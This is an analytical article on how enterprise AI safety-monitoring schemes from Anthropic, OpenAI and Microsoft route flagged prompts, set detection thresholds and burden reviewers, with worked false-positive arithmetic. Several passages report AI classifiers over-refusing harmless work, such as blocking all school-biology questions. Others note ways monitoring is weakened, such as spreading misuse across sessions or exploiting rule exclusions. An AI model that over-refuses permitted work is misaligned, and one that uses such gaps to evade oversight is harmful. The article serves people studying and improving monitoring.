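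On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Amazon's standard terms let its staff read flagged traffic to Fable 5, but under EFS, neither the cloud provider's staff nor Anthropic's may review the content.

Anthropic says that the customer's people "take it from there" after a flag, but it doesn't explain in the announcement whether it also learns that a case exists, or what it would do if the customer ignored one. Its documentation contains a general exception that lets it keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session, whatever the arrangement. Pogorelec reports that under EFS Anthropic keeps no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. The two statements are hard to reconcile for flagged sessions, and a bank's lawyers would want the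 contract to specify whether Anthropic may keep copies of them.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's design starts much the same way. According to OpenAI's documentation, a customer that wants ZDR with Private Safety Processing must set up storage that it controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together and produce an alert if they find a risk.

The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the risk. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to take action against the customer. The customer can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, can share content with OpenAI.

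Suppose the four IT requests produce a signal marked as a severe cyber risk. OpenAI's staff can't read the requests, so they wouldn't know that the insurance company was moving its database to a new supplier. The company could explain this, but to be convincing it might have to show OpenAI the prompts about its passwords and network. It would then have to choose between keeping those prompts confidential and keeping its access to the model. OpenAI hasn't stated in the preview how severe a signal must be before it acts, or whether it acts before hearing from the customer.

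*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. An update to the detection software could change which activity produces a signal, even if the customer's storage and keys stay the same.

OpenAI has two further arrangements with similar names. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted logs, which its staff may not review unless the law requires it. In the August preview, OpenAI described a version of its own storage for which only the customer would hold the keys. The current documentation mentions encryption in this arrangement but does not specify who holds the keys.

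Safety Retention gives OpenAI's staff much more access. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can notify a customer in writing and then make a model ineligible for ZDR for that customer. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies, and its staff may read it. Retention of all other content stays the same. So a customer that chose OpenAI because OpenAI's staff would never see any prompts could lose that protection for the most sensitive ones.

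| Arrangement | Who stores the content | What the vendor's staff may see | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention, bought directly | Anthropic | Flagged content, through approved reviewers | Anthropic, as a condition of using the model |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with ZDR | The customer | No content | The customer, if eligible |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The category and severity of an alert | The customer, if OpenAI approves |
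| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | No content, unless the law requires it | OpenAI, after written notice |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Flagged content | OpenAI, after written notice |

Images are an exception in all of OpenAI's arrangements. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

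### Who sets the detection threshold

The vendor appears to set the threshold in both systems. Anthropic's announcement and retention documentation don't describe a setting that lets a customer make detection more or less sensitive, and neither do OpenAI's preview and data controls documentation. The controls they describe cover storage, keys, retention and access.

Anthropic's announcement includes the sentence "customers control how data gets reviewed", which an administrator could easily take to include the threshold. The examples suggest that customers only decide who looks at a signal after the monitoring has produced it. A statement from Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, is more precise: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud provider operates the detection, but the bank still can't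 set the threshold.

The closest thing to an adjustment applies to a different set of safeguards, which block cybersecurity requests as they arrive. An organisation that does legitimate security work can apply to Anthropic for a suitable tier of access, which an administrator can assign by role or workspace. On Amazon Bedrock, this access requires EFS. But Anthropic defines the tiers and warns that its classifiers may still block some approved work.

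A customer can still create a second threshold after the vendor's. Security teams commonly write rules to prioritize some alerts and leave others unopened. If the insurance company feeds Safety Cases into the same queue, it could set a rule that sends only certain types to an analyst. An OpenAI customer could likewise investigate only the most severe alerts. Anthropic's software might therefore detect the IT employee's pattern, but the company might still miss it because of a rule somebody wrote years ago to keep the queue manageable.

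An administrator can state the severity level that her company chose for a guardrail in Foundry. For a Safety Case, she can explain who received it and why that person opened it, but only the vendor could explain how much suspicious activity it takes to create one. If too many cases turn out to be harmless, she can only complain to the vendor or read fewer of them.

### What "fully automated review" changes

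EFS has three options that customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review. With fully automated review, no human at Anthropic looks at a flag. Anthropic's documentation calls the corresponding setting "Anthropic Human Review off", which is clearer, because "fully automated review" suggests that no human anywhere looks at a flag or that software decides what happens to the employee.

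According to Anthropic, automated systems carry out the first review under ordinary 30-day retention, and a person may then review anything they flag. Turning off human review removes that second step but, as far as Anthropic's description goes, doesn't change what the software looks for. The customer's own staff can still investigate every case, but if they don't, a flag may get no human review.

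The documentation describes the setting as separate from EFS with ZDR. A customer could apparently leave its data with Anthropic but exclude Anthropic's reviewers, which might suit a company that is concerned about who reads its prompts but not where they are stored. A company that moves its data into its own cloud should still check the review setting, since the storage option alone may not determine who can read the data.

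Anthropic states that none of the three options changes the model's behaviour, its price or how many requests a customer can send. The options do remove some features. With human review off, customers can't submit new work to Anthropic's batch service, which processes large numbers of requests in the background, or start sessions in Claude Managed Agents, which runs agents for them. Under EFS, customers that use their own key also can't have the newest models return answers in a guaranteed data format. If the insurance company summarises thousands of claims overnight as a batch, it may have to rebuild that process before it can stop Anthropic's staff from reading flagged prompts.

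### Whether the customer is the right reviewer

Customers told Anthropic that confidentiality was their reason for wanting to do the review themselves, and for some it is decisive. A law firm may be unable to let even a careful outsider read a client's privileged documents, and its own reviewers may already have the necessary training and clearance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a financial-sector group worked with Anthropic on the conditions for review, including when a human may look. The group's members include the security chiefs of several of the largest US banks.

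The customer also has information that no vendor has. A reviewer at the insurance company can check whether the IT department planned to move the database that month, ask the employee or their manager, and find out whether the owner of a suspicious account was on holiday when it sent the prompts. This knowledge matters more than usual when misuse is spread over many sessions, because the pattern consists of harmless requests and the innocent explanation often lies outside the chat. Anthropic says that a person adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

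But the banks that helped to design EFS are unusually well equipped to do this because they have large security departments. A smaller company may have only one IT manager, who also has other duties. Anthropic's guide to safety tools for developers lists an internal human review system under "Comprehensive Safeguards", so the company evidently doesn't assume that every customer has one. A Safety Case about biological weapons could reach someone who doesn't know how to judge it. If the IT manager dismisses the case, the customer might record a completed review even though the reviewer wasn't qualified to do it.

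A reviewer inside one company also sees only that company's cases. Someone using stolen accounts at five insurers could look like a minor oddity at each. A reviewer at the vendor might recognise the same method in all five, if the rules allowed her to see the cases. OpenAI's signals might show that the cases fell in the same category at about the same time, but the detail that would connect them is in the prompts.

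Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", but it is unclear whether this covers their employees, who may end up with less privacy than before. A company with ordinary ZDR and no logs of its own kept nothing that its employees typed. As The Stack points out, EFS still requires customers to store data for monitoring, under their own retention policies. The trainer's threatening letter would now be in the company's storage, and the company would decide who could open it and for how long.

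The most serious objection is that the customer itself could misuse the model. Vendors monitor for cyberattacks largely to protect people other than the customer. If a security firm broke into a competitor's network on its director's orders, the Safety Case would go to the director's own staff, who have obvious reasons to find nothing. Ordinary screening of individual requests continues under EFS and might block part of the attack, but the firm could get around it by spreading the work over many sessions.

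Under EFS, if the head of IT made the four requests, the Safety Case may well arrive in that person's own queue. OpenAI's design handles this case better because a signal reaches somebody outside the firm. For the same reason, it is worse for the innocent IT employee, whose company may have to disclose its prompts to clear up a misunderstanding. A vendor could reduce both problems by letting an independent reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, read the few cases that the customer and the vendor dispute. Neither company's announcement describes such an arrangement.

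## How the threshold fixes the number of wrong flags

Most of the flags that reach a reviewer may be wrong, whether the reviewer works for the vendor or the customer. For a given classifier and mix of prompts, the threshold determines how many are wrong.

### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, recall r and the false positive rate f. If staff send N prompts, bN of them are misuse, and the system correctly flags brN. The other (1 − b)N prompts are harmless, and the system wrongly flags (1 − b)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves:

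precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If misuse is rare, 1 − b is close to 1, and precision depends mostly on the ratio of f to br. A classifier that catches every case of misuse gets about half its flags right if its false positive rate equals the base rate. If its false positive rate is ten times the base rate, about ten in eleven of its flags are wrong.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects network break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from two attempted intrusions. If the software catches all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even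 with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful the software can be. He admitted that his probabilities were subjective, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact values. Even if attacks were ten times as common, only about 17% of alarms would be real at the higher false alarm rate.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose the staff of a large organisation send 100,000 prompts a day, 10 of which are misuse, and the administrator can choose between two thresholds.

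| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Correct flags a day | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong flags a day | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 11% |
| Missed cases a day | 1 | 4 |

Raising the threshold removes about 950 wrong flags a day and lets three more cases of misuse through. At the higher threshold, about eight in nine flags are still wrong. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.006%, or six wrong flags in 99,990 harmless prompts.

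Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the classifier stays the same. The example at the start had a base rate of 0.5% and a precision of 17%. At this organisation's base rate of 0.01%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.4%. Customers can therefore learn very little from a vendor's precision figure without the base rate behind it.

The administrator can only choose among the combinations of missed attacks and false alarms that the classifier makes possible. Axelsson describes these as a curve from flagging nothing to flagging everything, along which catching more attacks means raising more false alarms. Reducing both errors at once takes a better classifier or more information about each prompt.

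### Whose costs count

Neither threshold is better until somebody decides how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard rule for doing this. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive, c_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative) and p for the probability that a prompt is misuse. Flagging the prompt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap when:

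p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and Elkan points out that they needn't be financial. The rule can also justify acting on an unlikely possibility. In his example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Suppose a wrong flag costs 2, for a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a miss costs 10,000. The cut-off is then 2/10,002, or about 0.0002, so the organisation should flag any prompt with at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of being misuse. But most of that 10,000 may fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a fraud. If the organisation bears only 100 of it and ignores the rest, its cut-off becomes 2/102, or about 0.02, which is about a hundred times as high, and it flags far fewer prompts.

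If we return to the full 10,000 and add a loss of 200 for the wrongly flagged employee, the cut-off is 202/10,202, which is also about 0.02. The next table adds the remaining combination and applies each set of costs to the two thresholds in the earlier example.

| Costs that the organisation counts | Wrong flag | Miss | Cut-off | Daily cost, lower threshold | Daily cost, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
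| Reviewer's time; everyone's loss from a miss | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 12,000 | 40,100 |
| Reviewer's time; its own loss from a miss | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 2,100 | 500 |
| Reviewer's time and employee's loss; everyone's loss from a miss | 202 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 212,000 | 50,100 |
| Reviewer's time and employee's loss; its own loss from a miss | 202 | 100 | 0.67 | 202,100 | 10,500 |

The lower threshold gives the smaller loss only in the first row, where the organisation counts the victims of misuse but not the employees it wrongly flags. The second and third rows have the same cut-off of 0.02, although the organisation counts only its own losses in the second and everyone's in the third. The cut-off alone therefore doesn't show whether an organisation took other people's losses into account.

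The figure of 200 is the least reliable of these numbers, because it averages flags that a reviewer dismisses in seconds with a few that lead to a disciplinary meeting. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent starting points. For example, a reviewer spends time on correct flags too, so the 2 strictly applies to those as well. Including it changes the first cut-off only from 2/10,002 to 2/10,000.

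Anthropic has reasoned in this way about its model Fable 5, though without publishing any costs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company made the cybersecurity margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Something like this does follow from the rule when c_FN is large enough. Much of the burden fell on biologists who couldn't use the model, while most of the benefit went to the people who would suffer from a biological weapon.

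### What a score of 0.9 means

The cost rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches how often misuse occurs, so that nine in ten prompts with a score of 0.9 are misuse. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard model, which screens prompts and responses, and tests it with a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. The thresholds could differ because the costs differ or because the scores behave differently on the two kinds of text. Either way, a threshold of 0.8 means little without the name of the model and the kind of text.

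Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's decisions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct decisions, and average the gaps, so a perfect ECE is 0. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, with ECEs between 0.126 and 0.368. The guard models did better, averaging 0.13 on datasets that don't overlap with their known training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.0875 for its own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, an established competitor.

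These averages can make a model look better calibrated than it would be on ordinary office prompts, because half of Hu's items are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on the harmful items but 0.730 on the harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most harmless items. In a workplace where nearly every prompt is harmless, the second figure is the better guide. The pattern was reversed for OLMo-2-7B, which tends not to flag prompts. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

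Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the log odds behind a score by a constant fitted on held-out data and so pulls extreme scores towards the middle. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a model ranks the items, so it can't correct a ranking that puts a harmless prompt above a harmful one.

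Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan proved a formula for correcting it, which is simplest in odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't). If half of the test items were misuse, the corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the odds of misuse in the workplace. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. In the invented organisation, the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Lek and colleagues explicitly assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common when they convert LLaDA-Guard's scores into probabilities, so a customer using those probabilities would need this correction.

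Under the same correction, the cost rule's cut-off of 0.0002 corresponds to a score of about 0.67, and its cut-off of 0.02 to about 0.995. An administrator who thinks of 0.9 as strict and 0.99 as very strict might never try 0.995, the setting that takes the employee's loss into account. However, Elkan's formula assumes that only the base rate has changed and that harmless prompts at work look like the harmless items in the test, which they usually don't.

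### Error rates on public test sets

Hu's test is useful because it measures both kinds of error for every model on the same items. It combines seven public datasets. Among them, XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, and WildGuard contains attempts to bypass safety rules. Each dataset contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, for a total of about 1,400 items.

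| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

All four guard models flagged fewer harmless items than the 32.9% average for general-purpose models (Hu excluded the dataset on everyday moral judgments from this comparison). But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A customer whose policy is broader than the guard model's would have this problem at any threshold.

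Most models in the table are small and several are a couple of years old, so a current product may well do better. But these rates fall far short of what a workplace needs. At gpt-4.1-mini's rates, the invented organisation would get about 5,700 wrong flags a day and seven or eight correct ones.

Hu also compared the costs of open models under different conditions, and OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when 5% or less of the content was harmful. It misses more than half of harmful content, but it rarely flags anything, so it makes few mistakes on harmless text. When a miss was weighted ten times as heavily as a wrong flag, models that miss less did better. In the first row of the table above, a miss costs 5,000 times as much as a wrong flag. With those costs, Hu's formula makes OLMo-2-7B about 60% more expensive than Qwen2.5-32B, even though only one prompt in 10,000 is misuse. An organisation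 therefore can't choose a classifier from the base rate alone.

There is some evidence on how rewording affects policies that customers write in words. Hu paraphrased the instructions for four models on three of the datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still erred in the same direction, flagging too much or too little. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction in four combinations, which is more worrying because the choice of letters has nothing to do with the policy. Hu reports only the direction of the errors here, so a paraphrase that doubled the number of wrong flags could still count as stable.

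OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its safeguard models doesn't give false positive rates. Both models had F1 scores of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, but an administrator can't calculate the number of wrong flags from that score. A model could get it with precision and recall both at 82.9%, with perfect recall and about 71% precision, or with perfect precision and about 71% recall.

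### Languages, dialects and professions

An average rate can hide large differences between groups of staff, and the published evidence on these differences is poor. Hu's items are all in English, and the results aren't broken down by dialect or social group. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence in which somebody describes coming out to their parents. If a classifier reacts to mentions of identity, employees who write about their own lives might be flagged more often than colleagues who don't, but one example isn't enough to estimate how much more often.

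OpenAI tested its safeguard models in 14 languages, but with exam questions rather than classification tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI warns that these scores don't directly measure how well the models apply a policy. Still, a model that is worse at Yoruba will probably also misjudge more Yoruba prompts, though the test doesn't show whether it would flag too many or too few.

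Differences by subject, and so by profession, are easier to see. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43. Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
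| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% is almost meaningless because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. A biology teacher would have found the model unusable, even though a philosophy department would have noticed nothing. The test also measured the classifier at only one point in time, when Anthropic had deliberately made it very broad.

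The zero for computer security contrasts with what people in that profession reported. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger a rejection. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the zero if, as the tester suggests, the classifier flags practical tasks but not exam questions. A test made of exam questions would then miss most of the false positives that security staff experience.

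Anthropic has since narrowed the biology safeguards. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, in which the system passes a request to a less capable model. Everyday health questions, school biology and clinical work benefited most. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so the safeguards continued to affect professional biologists more than doctors. Biologists can apply for a programme with more permissive safeguards, so two people at the same drug company could send the same prompt and get different results if Anthropic has approved only one of them.

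### The rates that Anthropic publishes

Anthropic reports much lower rates of wrongly refused queries than the public tests do. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that screen mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The next generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

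That is the false positive rate in the better column of the invented example, 50 times the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson asked for. It also applies to a narrow category of misuse. An employer that also looks for threats, harassment, leaks and fraud would need several classifiers, and their false positives would add up.

The low rate comes from checking in two stages. A probe that takes little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. According to United Nations University, the probe picks out about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Out of 100,000 harmless prompts, roughly 5,500 would go to the second stage and about 50 would be refused. If an organisation copied the design but logged every first-stage hit as a flag, it would have about 110 times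 as many flags as if it logged only refusals.

Anthropic's published figures aren't all counted in the same way.

| Figure | Counted per | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Harmless query | Extra refusals caused by the first-generation classifiers |
| 0.05% | Query | Refusals after both stages |
| 5.5% | Exchange | Everything that goes to the second stage |
| Under 5% | Session | Every Fable 5 fallback, whether right or wrong |

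*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second generation, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, while Anthropic's summary gives it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Since almost all traffic is harmless, the two rates are nearly the same. But readers can't tell from either description how many of the refusals were correct.

The Hacker News (2026) makes a similar point about the figure for Fable 5. The figure includes genuine blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many prompts. If a session had 20 prompts and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.25% per prompt would affect about 5% of sessions.

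Relative improvements are harder still to interpret. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it announced that its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Later in the same post, the company describes around 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Permitting requests that had previously been correctly blocked would have lowered the number of interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, and that the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

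### Why a published rate doesn't carry over

A workplace's false positive rate is an average over the kinds of harmless prompt its staff send. At the rates in the June test, Fable 5 would block about 10% of a school's harmless prompts if one in ten were about biology and the rest were about mathematics and philosophy. It would block about 0.1% of an insurance company's harmless prompts if one in a thousand were about biology. The rates would differ even though both customers use the same classifier and neither has changed a setting.

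Like the biology teacher, the trainer who writes threatening letters for practice sends prompts that resemble misuse far more than the company's average prompt does, so her false positive rate could be many times the company's. A new training course could raise the company's rate for a month.

Public test sets are likely to overstate the rate of wrong flags for ordinary office work, since they include harmless items that are meant to be difficult. They could also understate it. Hu's items are single exchanges, whereas an employee may paste in a forty-page contract with an alarming phrase in the middle. In an example from Lek and colleagues, moving the words "credit card details" within a prompt changed some guard models' verdicts. Two of the guard models in Hu's comparison had also been trained on data that overlapped with one of the datasets, which can make a model look better than it would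 on new material.

The tests are also too small to measure low false positive rates precisely. Hu's benchmark has about 700 harmless items. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would probably flag none of them, and one with a rate of 0.1% would often flag none either. In the invented organisation, the second classifier would produce about 50 more wrong flags a day than the first. The 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics are even weaker evidence, since a classifier that wrongly blocked 6% of such questions would still have about a 6% chance of blocking none. To show with reasonable confidence that a rate is below 0.05%, a customer would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts from its own staff and get no flags.

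Recall also transfers poorly from one kind of misuse to another. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the new classifiers and found one serious weakness. That is good evidence about determined attackers seeking help with weapons, but not about an employee who quietly asks for help falsifying an expense claim. A company would have to sample its own unflagged prompts to estimate how many such requests it misses.

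### When the classifier changes

A threshold is specific to the score scale of one version of one classifier. Suppose a company flags everything with a score of 0.9 or more, and the vendor corrects the model's overconfidence with temperature scaling. A prompt that scored 0.99 before the correction would score about 0.85 afterwards with the smallest constant that Hu fitted, or about 0.62 with the largest, so the company would stop flagging it. The decisions of the models Hu tested don't change, as Hu observes, because those models flag at 0.5, the one score that the correction doesn't move. At any other threshold, improving the calibration changes who gets flagged.

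Retraining a classifier can change how it ranks prompts as well as the scores it gives them. Anthropic retrained two of Fable 5's classifiers within two months of the model's launch. In late June, it trained a new cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. The new version blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure for that increase. In August, it introduced a retrained biology classifier, for which it had rewritten the rules defining what counts as dangerous. A company that compared its blocked requests in July with those in September might have mistaken the effect of retraining for a change in its staff's behaviour.

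The June test includes a warning about this, because the classifier runs on the vendor's servers and can change while the model's name stays the same. The graded filters that customers do control can change in the same way. If Microsoft retrained the classifier behind a "medium" threshold for violence, the trainer's letter could be rated medium instead of low, and the company's records would still show the same setting.

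A customer could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of its own prompts, some harmless and some not, and running them through the old and new versions. If the new version flagged more of the harmless ones, the administrator could raise the threshold until the rates matched, and then check how much misuse the new setting missed. This works best when the filter gives a numerical score and the customer can still run the old version. If the filter offers only three settings, the administrator can only pick the one closest to the old rate.

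## The burden on reviewers and on the people flagged

In the invented organisation whose staff send 100,000 prompts a day, the lower threshold produces about 1,009 flags a day. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, reading them takes roughly 34 hours, which is full-time work for five people. The higher threshold produces 56 flags, which one person could read in under two hours.

If the organisation chose the lower threshold but employed only one reviewer, it could catch less misuse than at the higher threshold. She could read 210 flags in seven hours. If she took them in the order they arrived, she would get through about a fifth of the queue and find about two of its nine real cases. At the higher threshold, she would have read all 56 flags and found all six real cases among them. She could avoid this loss by starting with the highest scores, because those 56 flags would then come first.

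Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a version of this with cyberattack alerts. They ranked the alerts by risk instead of using a fixed threshold, so that analysts could read down the list until they ran out of time. The ranking used five signs of risk, including the alert's severity, its rarity and how many different detection rules the same machine had set off within a short period. On average across eight datasets, a randomly chosen real alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen false one. Ranking by severity alone gave 72%, and a random order would give 50%.

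Ranking prompts by risk suits a security team better than it suits the employees the team monitors. Whether anyone reads the trainer's threatening letter would depend on what else arrived that day, so the administrator couldn't tell her in advance which prompts someone would read. She would also get a higher risk score if the system treats rare behaviour as risky and nobody else at the insurance company writes threats.

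### Microsoft's alert queue

In *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, Microsoft expects customers' policies on risky AI use to generate more alerts as AI use spreads, until analysts can't review them all by hand.

Microsoft's *Investigate Insider Risk Management activities* explains that the software combines everything about one employee into a single alert, so 1,009 flagged prompts from 300 people would produce at most 300 alerts. The software grades each alert's severity as high, medium or low, using a calculation the customer can't change, and Microsoft tells analysts to start with the high ones. An alert that nobody has triaged can become more severe if the employee does more of the same. The software deletes alerts that are still untriaged after 120 days.

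Analysts can save time by reading Microsoft Copilot's summary of an alert instead of opening it. A separate AI agent can sort alerts into "Needs attention", "Less urgent" and "Not categorized". These categories were due to appear in every customer's main queue by mid-October, according to Microsoft's notice *MC1430536* (2026). An administrator can correct the agent in ordinary language, for example by telling it that an action is normal business for a certain group. The agent adapts within a few hours, according to Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks*. The administrator's instruction then acts as a second threshold, written in words. If the team never clears its queue, the software may delete "Less urgent" alerts before anyone reads them.

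Analysts can also dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, which would take more than 13 hours to review at two minutes each. Bulk dismissal is sensible when a faulty rule has flagged 400 people for the same harmless action, but an analyst could just as easily use it to skip the reviews and finish work sooner.

The records don't necessarily distinguish the two. The software records a dismissed alert as benign, even though one of the reasons an analyst can give, "Alerts for this user contain too much activity", describes the analyst's workload rather than the employee's conduct. Microsoft's guidance lists another reason as "Activity is impactful enough for me to investigate further", which is presumably missing a "not". If the company later calculated its false positive rate from dismissals, it would count alerts that nobody had properly examined as proven mistakes.

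### When the workload sets the threshold

Reviewers can also shorten the queue by changing what triggers an alert. If an administrator turns on inline alert customization, analysts and investigators get an option called "Reduce alerts for this activity". According to Microsoft's *Configure inline alert customization in insider risk management*, they can accept Microsoft's recommended higher thresholds, raise the thresholds themselves or stop the policy from detecting the activity. The change applies to the whole policy, so an analyst who is tired of one employee's alerts can raise the threshold for everyone the policy covers.

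Letting analysts change the threshold helps with a problem in Communication Compliance, where the reviewers who see the errors can't change the settings. But it gives the decision to somebody who benefits from a shorter queue. Suppose an analyst with 200 other alerts keeps seeing the trainer's practice letters and raises the threshold. The queue shrinks, which looks like an improvement. A real threat that now falls below the threshold produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to lower the threshold again.

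Microsoft's training page *Manage alert volume in insider risk management* recommends inline customization and bulk dismissal to teams with too many alerts. None of the page's remedies involves checking what the new settings would miss.

An organisation can reasonably take workload into account, but it also chooses how many reviewers to hire. Using the costs given earlier, an organisation that counts the victims of misuse but not the employees it wrongly flags does better with the lower threshold, so it ought to hire the five reviewers. A finance director who pays for only one has in effect chosen the higher threshold, probably without knowing that the decision affected the threshold at all.

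There is good evidence that this sort of narrowing accumulates. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in specific circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the risky ones first.

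Many of the exclusions were also easy to exploit. An attacker with no special privileges could get past 64% of those based on a file's location or name by choosing the right filename. The insurance company's written exception for training material has the same weakness. The collection is public and its maintainers are specialists, so a private company's settings might behave differently, and might well be worse because fewer people look at them.

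Surveys suggest that DLP teams similarly relax enforcement under pressure. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), which polled 433 IT and security professionals, reports that false positives and business pressure limited how far organisations enforced their rules. Cyberhaven's *2025 DLP Disconnect Report* (2025) describes teams loosening enforcement because of slow performance, false positives and user complaints. Cyberhaven sells a competing product and has an interest in making older tools look bad, but the alliance's survey reports similar problems.

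### Alert fatigue in security teams

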